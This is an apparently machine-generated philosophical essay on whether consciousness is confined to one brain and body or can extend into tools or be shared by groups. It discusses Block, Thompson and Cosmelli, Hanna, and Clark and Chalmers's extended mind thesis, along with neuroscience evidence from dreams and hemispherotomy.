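# Whether consciousness belongs to one brain and body, or can be shared by a group or extend into the environment

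## What the question asks

The question of where consciousness is located has two parts: which physical things and processes make up a conscious mind, and what kinds of thing can have one. The ordinary answer is that each mind belongs to one brain in one body and is not shared with anyone else. Several philosophers and scientists reject part of that answer. The neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli and the philosopher Evan Thompson hold that the processes crucial for consciousness include the body and its environment. In *Spreading the Joy?*, Clark (2009) describes their view and argues against it. Cochrane (2021) explores the possibility that two people whose brains were neurally connected could share a single experience. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2015) argues that anyone who thinks minds are physical should accept consciousness in groups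 whose members are scattered over a wide area.

It is easy to mistake these claims for one another, partly because the word "consciousness" has more than one meaning.

### Four things called consciousness

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls consciousness a "mongrel concept" because people use one word for several different things and then reason as if there were only one. Block compares this to seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence who used "degree of heat" for both heat and temperature. Source A came out hotter than source B when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but B came out hotter when they measured how much ice each melted in a given time. Both results were correct because the tests measured different things. Four meanings of "consciousness" can cause similar confusion in the dispute over where minds stop.

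Experience is the felt side of mental life, such as the ache of a bad tooth. Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, give the blueness of the ocean and the sound of seagulls as examples. Philosophers call it phenomenal consciousness and usually explain it with a phrase from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats, which says that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, from the inside. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, writes that there is presumably something it is like to be a cat and nothing it is like to be a table. Block admits that every definition of experience is circular and that one can only point to examples. Block also thinks that experience is distinct from anything describable as information processing. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, write that the everyday phrase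 "what it is like" doesn't imply this, and that one can use it while leaving open whether science will explain experience in other terms.

Awareness, which Block calls access consciousness, is having information available for reasoning, report and the control of action, whether or not one feels anything. Block gives an example of experience without awareness, in which someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill is running outside the window and has been for some time. On Block's reading, which he says relies on introspection, the person experienced the noise all along but could think about it and mention it only from noon. People with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet some of them reliably guess whether a line flashed there was vertical or horizontal. They cannot use the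 information freely, so they lack both awareness and experience of the line. As an example of awareness without experience, Block imagines a patient who has learned to prompt these guesses at will and simply knows that a line is there, without any visual feeling of it. He knew of no real patient like this.

Researchers still dispute whether experience and awareness ever actually occur without each other. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, argue that every conscious state has to meet both conditions, so content that nothing else in the system has accessed is unconscious. Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction*, replies that this rules out Block's view by definition, when Block might be wrong about the facts but has made no conceptual mistake. Both sides accept that the two concepts differ, which is enough to let us ask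 about experience separately.

Bermúdez (2024), in *Self-Consciousness*, defines self-awareness as being aware of oneself, and calls the formula deceptively simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* gives an example that complicates it. A person who sees an old photograph of themselves without realising who is in it is aware of someone who is in fact them, but they are not self-aware in the relevant sense until they think "that's me". Researchers have looked for self-awareness in animals by painting coloured spots on the foreheads and ears of anaesthetised primates and giving them a mirror when they woke. Block reports that chimpanzees aged seven to fifteen usually tried to wipe the spot off, while monkeys did not, and that human babies do nothing similar until the second half of their second year. Perhaps the test measures only an understanding of mirrors. Either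 way, Block thinks nobody should conclude that monkeys and dogs feel no pain.

The ego is the sense or idea of being a separate, lasting "I", with a boundary and a history. Someone may blush over a remark they made twenty years ago because they feel they are still the person who made it. *Consciousness and Inner Awareness* (Farrell and McClelland, 2017) discusses depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel that the self or parts of it are estranged or missing. One patient reported feeling so detached from a pain that "it feels as if it were somebody else's pain". The philosopher Alexandre Billon takes such reports to mean that the pain still occurs but the sense of owning it has weakened. Dan Zahavi, another philosopher, holds that every experience, even in illness, comes with at least a tacit sense that it is one's own.

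The ego is also distinct from the subject, which is whoever or whatever has an experience. Farrell and McClelland distinguish having an experience appear to you from appearing to yourself as its owner. The patient with the detached pain is still the one in pain, and so is still its subject. A report that the "I" has faded therefore does not show that the experience belongs to nobody or has spread to other people.

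"Conscious" can also mean awake and responsive, as when a doctor asks whether a patient is conscious. Rosenthal and Weisberg warn against confusing this question with the question of whether a particular mental state is conscious. They think lizards and frogs could be awake without having any conscious states.

From here on, "consciousness" without a qualifier means experience. This choice affects what is in dispute. List, for example, grants that the FBI can be aware of facts in an investigation, but asks whether there is anything it is like to be such an organisation.

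### What a state is about, and what it consists of

People feel a toothache in the tooth, but the tooth need not be part of what produces the feeling. Clark uses this case to separate what a mental state is about, often called its "content", from its physical basis, the processes that make it up, often called its "vehicle". The processes that carry a thought about a distant beach may all lie inside the thinker's skull. The same distinction applies to perception. A passing car moves in the street, yet damage to one brain region, area MT, can leave a person seeing the world as a set of still moments.

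Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warns against attributing properties of the content to the vehicle, or the reverse. The warning favors neither side. For example, feeling an ache in a tooth does not show whether the tooth is part of the ache's physical basis.

The distinction also separates the question from an older debate with a similar name. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge defended "externalism" about content, roughly the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. One can accept that and still place all the machinery of thought in the head. Clark and Wheeler (2015), in *Extended Consciousness*, both insist that the dispute over extended minds is about where the machinery is. Naive realism about perception may not fit this division. Naive realists, such as M. G. F. Martin, hold that some of the objects a person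 perceives are constituents of the experience. Clark concedes that this view, if correct, might blur the line between content and vehicle, and he leaves it aside.

A second distinction is between causing a state and constituting it. To cause a state is to bring it about from outside, and to constitute it is to be part of what it consists in. An oven helps cause a loaf of bread, for example, whereas flour is part of the loaf. Turning your head helps cause a new experience by bringing something new into view, but Clark points out that the movement need not be part of that experience. Once the head has turned, the altered brain activity might be enough by itself for the person to believe, say, that there is a pink elephant in the room.

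Defenders of the extended mind and their critics agree that the body and the world causally shape experience. They disagree about whether the body and the world are ever also part of experience, as flour is part of a loaf while the oven only bakes it. The difference is hard to observe, because removing either the flour or the oven prevents the loaf. Similarly, when an experimenter alters someone's body or surroundings and the person's experience changes, the result fits both views, and choosing between them requires further argument.

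### Materialism and functionalism

Materialism and dualism come up repeatedly in these arguments. Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is made up of physical things and processes. Dualism is the view that the mind is something other than the physical. Accepting or rejecting materialism does not by itself determine where the physical basis of a mind lies. Gertler observes that a dualist could hold that the mind depends on the body alone, or partly on things beyond the body.

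Functionalism is the view that what makes something a particular mental state is its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a memory is anything that stores information and delivers it in the right way to guide what the system does next. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have tended to assume that in humans only the nervous system fills these roles, but Wheeler notes that the theory does not require this. Functionalism is widely supported as an account of thinking but is far more contested as an account of experience, where Block assumes it is false. Even a materialist can reject functionalism about experience, for instance by holding that only living nerve tissue can feel anything.

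### The claims in dispute

With these terms it is possible to state the main claims separately.

1. A person's experience has its whole physical basis in that person's brain.
2. The basis includes other parts of the living body as well, but nothing beyond the skin.
3. The basis sometimes includes things outside the body, such as a tool or an object that the person is handling.
4. Two subjects can have one and the same experience.
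5. A group can itself be a subject, with experience over and above the experiences of its members.

The claims about brain, body and surroundings compete because each puts the boundary of one subject's experience in a different place. The claims about sharing concern how many subjects an experience can have, and those about groups concern what sort of thing a subject can be. A person can accept any one of these claims without accepting the next.

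Someone who decides that a churning stomach is part of fear, and not only a cause of it, has given up the idea that experience depends on the brain alone. But that person does not yet have a reason to say that a dog whose barking caused the fear is also part of it.

A tool might be part of a person's thinking without being part of any experience. In 1998 Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis, arguing that a notebook can hold some of its owner's beliefs if the owner relies on it much as other people rely on memory. Clark rejects extending the thesis to experience, and Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, records that both of them came to doubt that extension in later work. Alva Noë and Evan Thompson thought the step from thinking to experience was unavoidable. They wrote in a 2004 paper that if the vehicles of mental content lie partly outside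 the brain, then neural systems are not sufficient for consciousness. Clark answers that the original thesis covered only states that are not conscious, such as a belief that its owner is not thinking about at the moment.

Experience that extended into the environment would not thereby be shared. If two walkers read the same map, and the map were part of the physical basis of each walker's experience, there would still be two experiences with a component in common, much as two houses can share a wall.

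Cochrane describes sharing, in the stricter sense that matters here, as a case in which the experiences of two subjects overlap, so that some single experiences belong to both at the same time. Two people who wince at the same noise have separate experiences, however similar, just as two people can read separate copies of a newspaper instead of the same copy. Since Cochrane's possibility involves a neural connection between brains, a person could accept it and still deny that any tool or outside object is ever part of an experience. The two people also remain separate subjects after their brains are connected.

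The claim about groups does not require shared experience either. *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), a reply to Schwitzgebel, describes his argument as giving the country a stream of experience distinct from those of the people in it. No citizen would need to share an experience with another, or notice anything the country felt.

Fellow feeling among a group's members is different from the group itself being conscious. Each singer in a choir may feel at one with the rest, and all of that feeling could belong to the individual singers. List sets aside the members' own experiences, including those that come with acting together. Two people who carry a piano downstairs have a joint aim, but this does not create a third party with its own aim. A company or a court may be organised tightly enough to have its own aims and beliefs and to act on them,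 but List tentatively argues that even such a group has no experience.

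## The view that experience needs only one brain, or one living body

Many neuroscientists and philosophers place the whole physical basis of experience in the brain. Others include the rest of the living body, so a heart or a gland could be part of that basis. On both views, each person's experience occurs within a single organism.

### The case for the brain alone

The brain-only position rests on neural sufficiency, the claim that the right activity in a brain is enough for an experience, whatever is going on elsewhere. Block calls this the orthodox view. Thompson and Cosmelli argue against it in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* and discuss Block's most extreme example, a brain that forms by chance out of drifting particles and has no body. Block holds that if this brain were in the same state as yours, it would have an experience that felt the same as yours, though it might not be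 about the same things.

Nobody can build such a brain, so the evidence must come from cases where experience continues while the body does less than usual. The philosopher Jesse Prinz points to phantom limb pain, in which a person feels pain in a limb they no longer have. He adds that people lose the experience of a body part when the brain area representing it is damaged, and that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity matches experience in both content and timing.

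Dreams are a more familiar case. In REM sleep, when the eyes dart about under closed lids, the sleeper is otherwise close to paralysed. Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *A dream EEG and mentation database*, pooled 20 sets of recordings from 505 people and 2,643 awakenings. In the recordings they analysed most closely, people who woke from REM sleep reported an experience 282 times and no experience 51 times.

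Siclari, Baird and colleagues, in *The neural correlates of dreaming*, looked for the brain activity that goes with such reports. They used EEG, recording electrical activity through 256 electrodes on the scalp. They woke 32 people a total of 233 times, and seven people trained in dream reporting a total of 815 times, and asked what had been going through their minds just before the alarm. Slow electrical activity at the back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was weaker before reports of experience than before reports of none. The team then monitored this region live in seven new sleepers to predict whether they would report a dream on waking. Among the usable awakenings, the team was right in 33 of the 36 where it predicted a dream and 21 of the 26 where it predicted no experience. Dreams with faces in them came with more fast activity near an area that responds to faces in waking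 life.

According to the commentary *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, some later studies replicated these results in part, while one that used the same method of repeated awakenings found no significant difference between awakenings with and without dream recall. When Wong and colleagues tried to distinguish these two kinds of awakening using three electrodes in their pooled data, their best average scores were 0.59 for non-REM sleep and 0.70 for REM sleep, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

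It is still unclear which brain activity goes with dreaming, but the argument for neural sufficiency relies only on the fact that people dream. A person lying still in the dark can seem to run down a street, so vivid experience does not require the matching movement or scene at the time. This does not show that the brain could produce such experience by itself, because the sleeper's heart and glands keep working and the brain has learned from years of waking life what streets look like.

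Electrical stimulation is more direct, because the experimenter acts on the brain and an experience follows. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (Lyu, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 63 neurosurgical patients with electrodes inside their brains. The team stimulated 660 sites on the inner surfaces of the two hemispheres. About 16% of the sites produced a simple sensation or movement in part of the body, and about 13% produced something more complex, such as a feeling of floating in space. The team discarded any effect that did not recur when they stimulated the same site again, and any that patients also reported in sham trials, which happened in only 3 of 1,837. Some sites that produced an experience lay millimetres from sites that produced nothing. The responsive sites tended to be connected to the posterior insula, a region deeper in the brain,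 so the effect depended on a wider circuit, not just the spot under the electrode.

Stimulating the brain can also produce experiences that a person's sense organs no longer provide. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years because of damage to her optic nerves. Surgeons placed 96 electrodes in her visual cortex, and 88 of them made her see flashes of light. After training, she could recognise some letters. Stimulating other parts of the brain has made people hear voices, feel pain or feel that they are falling, according to the review *Understanding the neural bases of bodily self-consciousness*.

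These cases show that people can see a flash without light entering the eye and feel a hand tingle without anything touching the skin. However, these people were already conscious and had working bodies, and the current only changed what they experienced. The body may sometimes have been involved in that change too. When Lyu and colleagues stimulated one region, patients felt foreboding along with changes in heart rate and sensations in the chest. The recordings don't show whether the heart contributed to the feeling or merely reacted to the same stimulation.

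### Brain tissue cut off from the body

A better test would use brain tissue that has lost its nerve connections with the body. Surgeons create something close to this when they treat severe childhood epilepsy with hemispherotomy, an operation that disconnects much or all of one hemisphere but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. The other hemisphere still supports a conscious person who can walk and talk. The disconnected tissue can't produce behavior, so researchers can't ask it whether it has experiences. If it does, it is what they call an "island of awareness".

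Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared EEG recordings of ten awake children before and after the operation. Seven had lost the connections of a whole hemisphere and three those of a large region towards the back of one. The team measured how steeply the strength of the brain's electrical activity falls off from slow frequencies to fast ones. The fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. The measure also works in locked-in syndrome, where a person is conscious but almost completely paralysed. (Such patients are themselves good evidence that experience doesn't depend on being able to move.)

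After surgery the fall became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children. In a comparison with recordings of 44 healthy children who took a nap in a clinic, the connected side of the patients' brains was closest to wakefulness, while the isolated side was between the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. It stayed there throughout the recordings, which continued for up to almost three years after the operation. Unlike in ordinary sleep, the isolated cortex lacked spindles, short bursts of activity that depend on a deeper structure, the thalamus.

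In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) found more normal activity with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. They scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy volunteers, and looked at the default-mode network, a set of regions that becomes more active when people remember or daydream. Only eight of the isolated hemispheres had enough undamaged tissue for the analysis. In those eight, activity across the network's regions still rose and fell together much as it did in the volunteers. Activity in some other regions usually falls when the network's activity rises, and this pattern was weaker in the isolated hemispheres.

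The two results are compatible. Bauer and colleagues think that consciousness requires activity in this network but that the activity doesn't prove consciousness. Colombo and colleagues note that similar networks can persist in coma and under general anaesthesia. The EEG results are better evidence, though not conclusive, that the isolated cortex has little or no experience. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be conscious while their EEG shows prominent slow waves, and people who wake from deep non-REM sleep sometimes report dreams.

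The operation cuts the cortex off from the thalamus and the brainstem as well as from the body. If the isolated cortex has no experience, the loss of its connections with these other parts of the brain could be the reason. Colombo and colleagues attribute the slow waves mainly to this loss. The healthy hemisphere also lost its connections with the other hemisphere but kept its deeper ones, and its activity didn't slow significantly. A lack of experience in the isolated cortex would therefore count against the idea that a large sheet of cortex is enough for experience, though a whole brain might still be enough. In Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?*, the philosopher Timothy Bayne, who worked on the EEG study, is tempted by the idea that a completely isolated brain could in principle be conscious. Bayne also notes that many researchers think consciousness evolved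 to help moving organisms deal with their surroundings, which would suggest that it is deeply connected with input and the control of behavior.

### What a vat would have to supply

Philosophers mostly use the brain in a vat to ask how anyone can know that the outside world is real. It is also an argument for neural sufficiency, because if a brain in a vat could have your experiences, your body would seem not to be part of them. Thompson and Cosmelli ask in response what it would take to build one, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett did before them.

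The vat must first keep the brain alive. The brain needs a protective casing, fluid to float in, and something to clear waste from the fluid. It also needs blood or a substitute, with a pump, a supply of oxygen and glucose, and a way to keep salts, proteins and other molecules at the right concentrations. Blood flow to a patch of brain tissue changes when that patch becomes more active, so the vat would have to continually adjust the supply to each region.

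The brain's needs at each moment depend largely on activity that the brain itself generates. An outside operator turning dials could not keep up, so the brain would have to help control the pump and the chemistry that keep it within safe limits. Thompson and Cosmelli point out that living organisms have this kind of mutual regulation. They also cite the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who thinks that a basic feeling of self arises from the brain's constant monitoring and regulation of the body.

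To give the brain ordinary perceptions, the vat must also stimulate its nerves. To reproduce the sight of a room, a device would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in the right pattern and update the pattern whenever the brain sent a command to move the eyes. Dennett argued that no computer could calculate these patterns fast enough, and that storing them in advance is hopeless because the possible sequences multiply too quickly. Every burst of stimulation would also disturb the chemical balance that keeps the brain alive. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best and probably the only solution is to give the brain physical, artificial sense organs and moving parts, and let it control them.

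The vat would now maintain itself and act on its surroundings under the brain's control. Thompson and Cosmelli call it a "surrogate body" because it would be organised like a body, even if it were not made of flesh. Anyone trying to show that the body is unnecessary would therefore have to build another one. Thompson and Cosmelli propose as a working hypothesis that the smallest system that can be conscious is an organism, with the brain as one of its parts.

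The last stage of the argument seems weaker if dreams count as experience. Any living brain needs life support, but it needs eyes and limbs, or substitutes for them, only to see and act normally. A vat that only had to sustain dreams might not need such substitutes. Thompson and Cosmelli leave open whether some kind of consciousness could exist with cruder input than a body provides.

### Supplying the conditions for experience

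A defender of the brain-only position can accept that a vat that kept a brain conscious would be a substitute body, and still hold that the body helps produce experience without being part of it. Block draws a similar line inside the brain. The "core" basis of an experience is the brain activity that makes it the experience it is, such as seeing red instead of green. Block counts the rest of the brain activity that consciousness requires as enabling conditions. Blood flow and hormones would be further background conditions.

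Thompson and Cosmelli reply that this can explain why someone sees a face, but not why they are conscious in the first place. Researchers find core activity by comparing, say, a person who sees a face with a person who sees a house, and both people are conscious throughout. Being conscious at all seems to depend on structures deep in the brain that help regulate the body and constantly exchange signals with it, including signals from hormones and the immune system. It is also not obvious whether the vat should include the glial cells that surround neurons, or the immune cells that affect mood and pain.

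This is a fair criticism of any theory that explains only the differences between experiences. But it doesn't by itself show that the body is part of experience, because the deep structures in question are in the brain, and a defender of neural sufficiency can include them. Thompson and Cosmelli also concede, following Hurley, that even if nobody could ever separate a brain from its body, a person's experience might still never change without a change in their brain. But they think the close connection between brain and body means that no good explanation of consciousness can mention only the brain.

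They can conclude from this that a brain without a body would feel nothing only if they also assume that consciousness is one of the ways a whole organism regulates its life. They compare a disembodied brain to a disembodied stomach, which might go through all the same internal states as one in a living animal but would not be digesting anything. The comparison works only if experience is like digestion in this respect. Block thinks it is not, and I can't see why the comparison would persuade someone who agrees with him.

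### Hanna's boundary at the skin

Hanna (2011), in *Minding the Body*, defends a position between the brain-only view and the view that experience extends into the world. Hanna thinks human experience occupies the whole living body, including the heart, the glands and the immune system, "right out to the skin" and no further. Only the whole animal is conscious, not its individual organs, but it is conscious with or through them. A transplanted liver or an artificial heart can replace the original organ as long as it does the same work in the body.

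One of Hanna's reasons is that if a vital organ fails and nothing replaces it, the animal dies and its consciousness ends. Another is that changes in organs other than the brain change what experience is like, as in a thyroid disorder or a surge of adrenaline. The brain-only view predicts both facts equally well, because a failing heart starves the brain of oxygen, and adrenaline could change how a person feels by acting on the brain.

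Hanna is aware of this danger and denies that everything experience needs is part of it. The body qualifies, on this account, because it is an integrated system that is both necessary and sufficient for a consciousness like ours. But a body without air is not sufficient for very long, and neither is a brain without blood. If air can be just an outside condition for the body, a defender of the brain-only view will ask why blood can't be the same for the brain. Hanna's answer has to rest on the way the organs work together as one living thing, which helps explain where the animal's boundary is but doesn't obviously show that its experience has the same boundary.

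Clark argues that the processes behind experience may be too fast for the body outside the brain to take part in them. Hanna accepts this for experience that a person can reflect on, but suggests that a slower, unreflective kind takes place in the rest of the body. On this account, much of what psychologists call unconscious processing is faintly conscious. The proposal is hard to test because people can't report on these states.

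### What evidence could separate the two positions

Defenders of both positions agree that human experience requires a brain and that the rest of the body affects what that experience is like. Block and Hanna also hold that nothing beyond the skin is part of experience, but Thompson and Cosmelli treat perception as a relation between an organism and its surroundings.

The ideal experiment would hold a person's brain activity fixed and change only the rest of the body. If the person's experience changed, the brain-only view would be false. But no report could show such a change, because the person could report it only if it affected their brain, and then their brain activity would not have stayed fixed.

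Less direct evidence could still make one position more plausible. Suppose engineers kept a whole brain, including the brainstem, alive with a simple pump and fixed chemical settings, and it showed the complex activity of a waking brain. This would be strong evidence against the claim that a working vat has to be a self-regulating body. If the brain recovered such activity only when it could control its own supplies, the claim would be much more plausible, although Block could still describe those controls as enabling conditions.

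Research on hemispherotomy offers more practical tests. Colombo and colleagues suggest stimulating the isolated cortex with magnetic pulses and recording the response with EEG, a method that can detect consciousness even when slow waves are strong. They also suggest testing whether the isolated cortex distinguishes familiar smells from unfamiliar ones in patients where it still receives signals from the nose. Signs of consciousness in the isolated cortex would be evidence that cortex can support experience without the thalamus, the brainstem or most of the nerve signals that normally reach it from the body. But the patient's heart would still supply the cortex with blood, so Hanna could still say that the experience belonged to a living body.

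## The view that tools can be part of the mind, and whether that includes experience

Hanna argued that consciousness does not extend beyond the body because a living body works as a single system. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a person and a tool can also work as a single system, and that the tool is then part of the person's mind. Later writers have disputed whether the argument applies only to thinking and belief, as Clark and Chalmers intended, or also to experience.

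### Otto's notebook

In their main example, two people want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

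Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Philosophers call this a standing belief, one a person holds without having it in mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had the belief before he opened the notebook. In their view, stored information counts as a belief because of what it does. The address in the notebook is there when Otto needs it, and together with his wish to see the exhibition, it explains where he walks. Saying instead that Otto believes only that the notebook contains the address would add an extra step to every explanation of his actions, and nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

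They also imagine a Twin Otto, whose body is exactly like Otto's but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. If the two men had different beliefs before they looked in their notebooks, while their bodies were still exactly alike, then part of what made up those beliefs was outside their bodies. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks that Otto has no belief about the address until he reads it. On that view, the twins' beliefs about the address differ only once they have read their notebooks, and by then their brains differ too.

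The rule behind the example is now known as the parity principle. Something in the world is part of thinking if it does a job that we would readily count as part of thinking were it done in the head. Clark and Chalmers introduce the rule with Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. They cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that turning a shape through 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to check whether a shape will fit, not just to position it. If a future player had a brain implant that turned the shapes as fast as the computer does, we would presumably count its work as thinking. Clark and Chalmers ask why we should treat the button differently, when the only obvious difference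 is that the turning happens outside the head.

Clark and Chalmers count only some useful objects as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it whenever it is relevant, can easily get at the information and automatically trusts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry at some point, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief has to meet this condition, since people might pick up some beliefs without noticing.

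Some later defenders of the thesis don't require a tool to do what the brain does. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a "second wave" of theorists holds that a tool can be part of thinking because it adds something the brain lacks. The dispute about experience has mostly concerned the original version, because the parity principle seems to apply to any mental state.

### Objections and replies

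If a person's beliefs can be stored in a notebook, they can also be stored in a phone, and anyone with a good internet connection might then seem to believe everything on Google. Critics call this problem "cognitive bloat". Chalmers replies that the bloat shrinks if people believe only what they endorse when they retrieve it, and shrinks further if they must also have endorsed it before. He is willing to accept whatever is left as surprising but true. The requirement of past endorsement seems to rule out most of the bloat, because many people trust the first search result as soon as they see it but have not accepted it before. However, this is the condition that Clark and Chalmers were least sure about.

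*Taking iPhone Seriously* raises another problem with the demand for automatic trust. Using the example of a smartphone with GPS, it argues that such trust conflicts with people's responsibilities in everyday activities. A driver, for example, ought to question a route that leads onto a railway line.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor mocked the thesis in his London Review of Books review of Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*. He asked whether minds literally have parts and, if so, roughly how many. He also imagined Inga asking Otto for the address and Otto looking it up in his notebook, which then seems to be part of a circuit that serves Inga too. Clark and Chalmers can answer that Inga does not routinely rely on Otto's notebook. They say much the same about a person who consults a guidebook once.

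Other critics point to differences between notebooks and human memory. Farkas (2019), in *Extended mental features*, notes that when Inga gives up a belief, many of her other beliefs change with it, whereas Otto has to correct each related entry himself. Chalmers thinks that treating such differences as decisive would be a kind of human chauvinism, since a creature could think without a memory like ours. For Farkas, the real issue is whether Otto has the belief just because his notebook does roughly what Inga's memory does, and people can argue about that without discussing where minds are located.

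The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that ink has meaning only because people give it meaning, while thoughts have meaning of their own. Chalmers replies that the contents of biological memory have no meaning of their own either, but get it from their relations to conscious states. Vold (2015), in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, adds that Otto could rely on his partner's memory instead of a notebook. The objection would not apply then, because the external store would be another mind.

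Adams and Aizawa also accuse Clark and Chalmers of mistaking a cause of thinking for a part of it. Blood circulation supports thinking without being part of it, and the same might be true of the notebook. Chalmers replies that his and Clark's argument relied on the claim that the notebook functions as memory, which nobody would say of blood, and not just on its connection to the mind. A critic can still reject that claim, but the charge of confusion seems mistaken.

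Gertler has defended the view that only conscious states are truly mental. This would exclude both Otto's stored belief and Inga's. Chalmers is content as long as Otto's notebook entry is as mental as Inga's memory. In 1998, he and Clark called the restriction to conscious states extreme, but perhaps the most consistent way to reject their conclusion.

Chalmers takes a different objection most seriously. It holds that perception is where the world affects the mind and action is where the mind affects the world, so whatever comes before perception or after action is outside the mind. Otto's notebook would then be outside his mind, because he has to look at it. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers replied that calling this "perception" begged the question, because if Otto and the notebook form one system, the information is only moving around inside it. They thought that recalling something visually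 could still be memory, as with the robot in *The Terminator*, whose memories appear as text in its visual field. Chalmers now admits that this was a stretch and that Otto plainly sees the notebook. He prefers to say that a belief can reach a person through perception and still be theirs, because it explains what they do in the same way as any other belief.

### Diva's missing circuit

Clark replied to Fodor in *Where is my mind?*, a 2009 letter to the London Review of Books. He began with an experiment in which researchers damaged one of a spiny lobster's neurons and replaced it with a silicon circuit, which restored the rhythm of the animal's chewing. He then imagined a woman called Diva, who loses the ability to do division after slight brain damage. An external silicon circuit takes over the missing step, so she can divide as before, and part of her thinking now goes on in the circuit.

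Clark then changed the case gradually. The chip could communicate with Diva's brain by radio instead of by wire, which seems to make no difference. It could also use her eyes or ears as an easy route for sending its results to her brain. At that point, he wrote, she has the kind of extended mind he and Chalmers had described.

Few people object to the first version. Chalmers reports that the leading critics Adams, Aizawa and Robert Rupert all accept that cases like Diva's would count as extended thinking. The chip does almost exactly what the lost brain tissue did, and it sits between perception and action, so Diva doesn't have to look at it or operate it. Farkas calls this sort of extension "fairly innocuous" and compares the device to a prosthesis.

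This led Chalmers to restate the thesis. If Diva's case were enough to prove it, even its best-known opponents would count as supporters, which he considers a hollow victory. Limiting the thesis to present-day technology would not help much, because its truth would then depend on the date. Block likes to say that it was false in 1995, when Clark and Chalmers wrote the paper, and became true with the smartphone. Chalmers now takes the controversial claim to be that things outside a person can be part of their mind because the person interacts with them through perception and action. This would include Otto's notebook and the Tetris screen but not Diva's chip.

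### Why Clark and Chalmers stopped at experience

In the 1998 paper, Clark and Chalmers found it "far from plausible" that consciousness extends outside the head in their cases. While the notebook is in Otto's pocket, his belief about the address involves no conscious experience. When he opens it, he experiences seeing the words, but the argument about stored belief does not show that the paper or ink is part of that experience.

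The Tetris example fits this division less well. A player who turns a shape on the screen is watching it, and Farkas points out that if the process extends over player and screen, it seems to include a conscious experience. Chalmers had suggested in 2008 that only the unconscious part of such processes extends. Farkas doubts that the conscious and unconscious parts can be separated so neatly, because the player solves the problem by seeing where the shape is. Farkas recommends keeping the Otto example and giving up Tetris. Someone whose brain was in the same state, but who was hallucinating the screen, could work out just as well whether the shape fits, which suggests that the real screen only causes the experience. Giving up Tetris would make the position consistent, but it would also remove the example that introduced the parity principle.

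Chalmers had also proposed a test in his 2008 foreword to *Supersizing the Mind*. Otto and Twin Otto are the same inside but differ in what they believe. To show that experience extends, one would need a similar pair, Olga and Twin Olga, who are the same inside but differ in what it is like to be them. Chalmers could not construct a convincing story of this kind. He suggested that experience might need very high-bandwidth access to information, meaning access to a great deal of it in a short time, and that our links with the environment are too limited for this.

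Clark developed this into the argument about speed that Hanna partly accepted. Experience might depend on groups of neurons coordinating their activity to within milliseconds, while the rest of the body passes on only slower signals because it has mass. Standing beliefs don't require such fast coordination. In the 1998 paper, Inga's friend Lucy has a poor connection between her memory and the rest of her brain, so she is slow to recall the museum's address, but she still believes it. If bandwidth matters to experience and not to stored belief, the thesis could apply to the beliefs in Otto's notebook but not to his experience.

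### Vold's reply about bandwidth

Vold argues that this explanation fails whether it is about the speed of processing outside the brain or the speed of the link between the brain and the outside world. Computers already carry out more operations per second than brains do. As for the link, Vold replies that vision keeps up with a rapidly changing scene, and that light reaches the eye faster than the brain can pass on what it receives.

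The comparison with computers doesn't prove much, because a fast computer could still have a slow connection to a person. The point about vision is better, and Chalmers accepts it. The amount of information travelling from objects to the eye is enormous. It falls sharply at the eye and again on the way to the brain, so perception can't have a lower bandwidth than the processes at the core of consciousness. Attention limits how much of this information a person can use, but it also limits the use of information from inside the brain.

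Vold also doubts that speed would matter even if the brain did have an advantage. The parts of a mechanical watch move at different rates, and the watch works as long as each does its job at the right time. Some unconscious processes are also fast, such as the adjustments an experienced driver makes, so a rule that excluded slow tools from experience might exclude them from much unconscious thinking too. Clark can answer that his claim was only about stored beliefs like Otto's, but then it doesn't defend the Tetris case.

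Chalmers's concession leaves some of what Clark said about timing unsettled, because a link can carry a lot of information and still be too slow to keep activity at its two ends synchronized.

### Information that is directly available

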